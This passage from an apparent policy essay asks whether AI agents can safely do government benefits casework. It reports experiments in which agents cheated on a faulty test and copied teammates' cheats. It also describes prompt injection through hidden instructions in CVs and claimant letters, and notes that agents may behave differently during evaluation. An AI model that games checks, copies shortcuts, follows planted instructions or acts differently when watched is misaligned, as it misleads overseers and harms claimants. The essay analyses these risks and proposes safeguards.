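Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied something closer to routine work. The 17 experiments involved about 20,000 agents and six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with automatic tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. The study counted an agent as cheating if it wrote code designed to pass the faulty test.

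In many of the experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, with each submission labelled as accepted or rejected. In the largest networks, each of 256 agents saw the work of six neighbours, without labels.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted by the automatic check | 94% |
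| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
| At least one cheating neighbour in a network of 256 | 44% |
| No cheating neighbour in a network of 256 | 2% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that saw those cheats still cheated. One explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. Another is that they find a working method in the record, which they can copy even if a reviewer has rejected it.

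The results are mixed on whether cheating continues on later problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, every agent followed the rule on the second problem.

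Cheating also varied by model. About four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one, so a government can't judge whether an agent will cheat by its supplier alone.

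Office paperwork can have the same problem as a faulty test. A form might refuse to save without a landlord's phone number even though the landlord has died. An agent could report the problem, or it could enter a made-up number that the form accepts. Other agents that consult past cases to see how to fill in the form would then be in much the same position as Vaid's agents. Performance targets could make this worse. When the instructions included a sentence saying that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated before seeing any other agent's work, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

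Still, these results are no reason to expect 94% of benefits agents to invent phone numbers, because every task was a programming problem and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. A claims agent would have different instructions and tools, and would routinely pass awkward cases to an official. But Vaid's agents could also stop and report the problem, so giving an agent an honest way out is not enough to prevent cheating.

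The experiments suggest some inexpensive precautions. An agency could start a new session for each claim, so that an agent doesn't carry a bad habit from one case to the next. It could also check work before the system marks it as accepted. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the system had already marked it as accepted.

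### Instructions hidden in a document

An agent can also stray from its task because of something it reads. If an employer asks an LLM to score job applications, and one applicant has hidden an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview, the model may follow that instruction. This is called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, uses this example to explain why it is so hard to prevent.

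An ordinary database can keep commands separate from data, so that it never runs a name typed into a form as a command. An LLM receives the employer's instructions and the CV as one stretch of text and predicts what should come next. Developers can mark the CV as untrusted and train the model to give it less weight, which helps, but nothing inside the model enforces the boundary. A filter for suspicious phrases doesn't solve the problem either, because there are endless ways to reword an instruction. David C, a technical director at the centre, thinks there may never be a complete fix.

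Government offices are particularly exposed because they have to read what the public sends them. A private company can ignore a strange attachment, but a benefits office usually has to consider a claimant's evidence. Few claimants would try this, but one wording that worked could spread quickly online.

The damage depends on what the agent can do after reading the document. David C recommends that a model processing somebody's text have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an agent that has just read a tenant's letter could add information to her claim, but could not approve it or open her neighbour's file. One way to do this is to have a model with no other powers read the letter and fill in fixed fields such as income and rent, and then have a separate program check those fields and calculate the award. The tenant could still get a false income entered, but benefits offices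 have long dealt with that kind of fraud.

### What existing tests leave out

A government that wants to know whether an agent is fit for casework will probably look first at benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, screened more than 1,300 papers for benchmarks that would help. They wanted a benchmark to:

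- test a whole process, in which later steps depend on earlier ones;
- use realistic tasks and data;
- cover work that public bodies do, or work under similar legal requirements;
- report what the agent costs to run;
- report whether it treats different groups fairly.

No benchmark met all of these criteria. Only 20.7% of the papers assessed reported cost and 1.9% reported fairness, and only one paper reported both. Eight benchmarks tested a whole process specific to the public sector, but they covered courts, climate finance, logistics and security, so a council would learn little from them about housing benefit.

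The exact counts are less certain than the overall finding because an LLM classified the papers. On 54 papers that the researchers also labelled, the LLM agreed poorly with them about which benchmarks tested a whole process. It tended to include too many, so it is less likely to have missed one that did. But it classified less work as public-sector than the researchers did, so it may have missed some relevant benchmarks. Others may have appeared since the study came out in January 2026.

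### Supervision after approval

Testing an agent before launch is also of limited use if nobody supervises it afterwards. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six officials from six German agencies about how their organisations oversee digital projects. Separate units handled data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and could veto a project. These units usually got involved when something changed, such as when a project began or used a new kind of data, and their work was mostly done once they had approved a system.

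This suits software that behaves the same way every day. But an agent may meet a new situation every few minutes and use several departments' databases, so the central unit can't review each event. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the staff who work alongside an agent will have to do much of the supervision, with some central coordination. However, interviewees said that staff outside the digital units often had heavy workloads and few digital skills, and saw such duties as a burden.

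Six people recruited through a course that one of the researchers coordinated cannot represent every German public body, let alone those in other countries, but their account is plausible. They found that projects went better when legal, security and operational staff worked in one team from the beginning, which an agency could copy without waiting for better technology.

### What an adequate trial would measure

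A good trial would give the agent a few thousand past claims in a copy of the real system that cannot make payments. The claims should include the usual share of difficult ones, and the agent should handle each from the first form to the final letter. The agency could then compare the agent's accuracy, cost (including the time staff spend on checking) and results for different groups with those of the existing service.

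That would show whether the agent can do the job. To find out whether it stays within its task, the agency would also have to test it with cases that tempt it to overstep, such as a form that cannot be completed honestly, a letter containing hidden instructions, and a past case in which somebody got away with a shortcut. The agency should count every attempt to exceed the agent's permissions, including blocked ones, because they show what the agent might do if somebody later loosened the controls. It should also run several agents together, as Vaid's results suggest, and time how long staff take to notice a problem, stop the agents and restore the records.

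Even a perfect result would leave some doubt. Suppose an agent takes an unauthorised action on one claim in 1,000. The chance that it gets through a trial of 3,000 claims without doing so is:

0.999^3,000 = about 5%

If an agent takes no unauthorised actions in a trial of that size, its rate is unlikely to be above one in 1,000. But at that rate, an agent handling a million claims would still take 1,000 unauthorised actions. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way after launch as in the trial. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. An agency should therefore keep testing after launch, with planted cases that look like ordinary ones.

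### Why clerical agents may be easy to contain

A claims agent should be among the easiest agents to contain, which is a good reply to most of these worries. It needs perhaps a dozen actions, such as opening a file, recording an income and requesting a document, and programmers can block everything else. The law sets the maximum award, so the payment system can reject anything higher. By contrast, a programming agent has to run code nobody has seen before, and a research agent needs the open internet. Rystrøm and colleagues acknowledge that the well-documented procedures of public bodies could in theory make agents easier to oversee there than elsewhere.

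These limits lie outside the model, so they work even if its training has failed or a letter has misled it. They support a weaker version of premise 6, that a well-built claims agent cannot do much beyond a short list of actions. They don't make the premise true as stated, because an agent can still game its task using only the actions it has, as the gym assistant may have done.

Logs also help, though less than people tend to assume. An agent's full reasoning can be so long and repetitive that nobody reads it. A list of the changes the agent made, with the old and new values, is much shorter, and ordinary software can scan it for oddities such as fifty claimants who suddenly share a bank account. The agent must not be able to edit that list.

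Agencies may not keep permissions narrow. Approvals take staff time, so an office whose staff accept 98% of an agent's drafts will be tempted to let it pay small awards by itself, and then larger ones. The six security agencies also recommend expanding an agent's powers in stages, but they want organisations to keep evaluating the agent and to take powers back when it fails. An office will find it difficult to take powers back if it has already cut the staff who gave approvals. Narrow permissions also don't protect against anyone with the authority to change them, including a leader who wants AI staff that obey every order.

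Agencies could at least keep people in charge of the actions that are hardest to undo. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency lists human intervention in irreversible or high-risk actions as one measure for overseeing agents. A housing-benefit office, for example, might let an agent make small increases to an award but require an official to approve any cut, because a tenant whose payments wrongly stop could lose her home.
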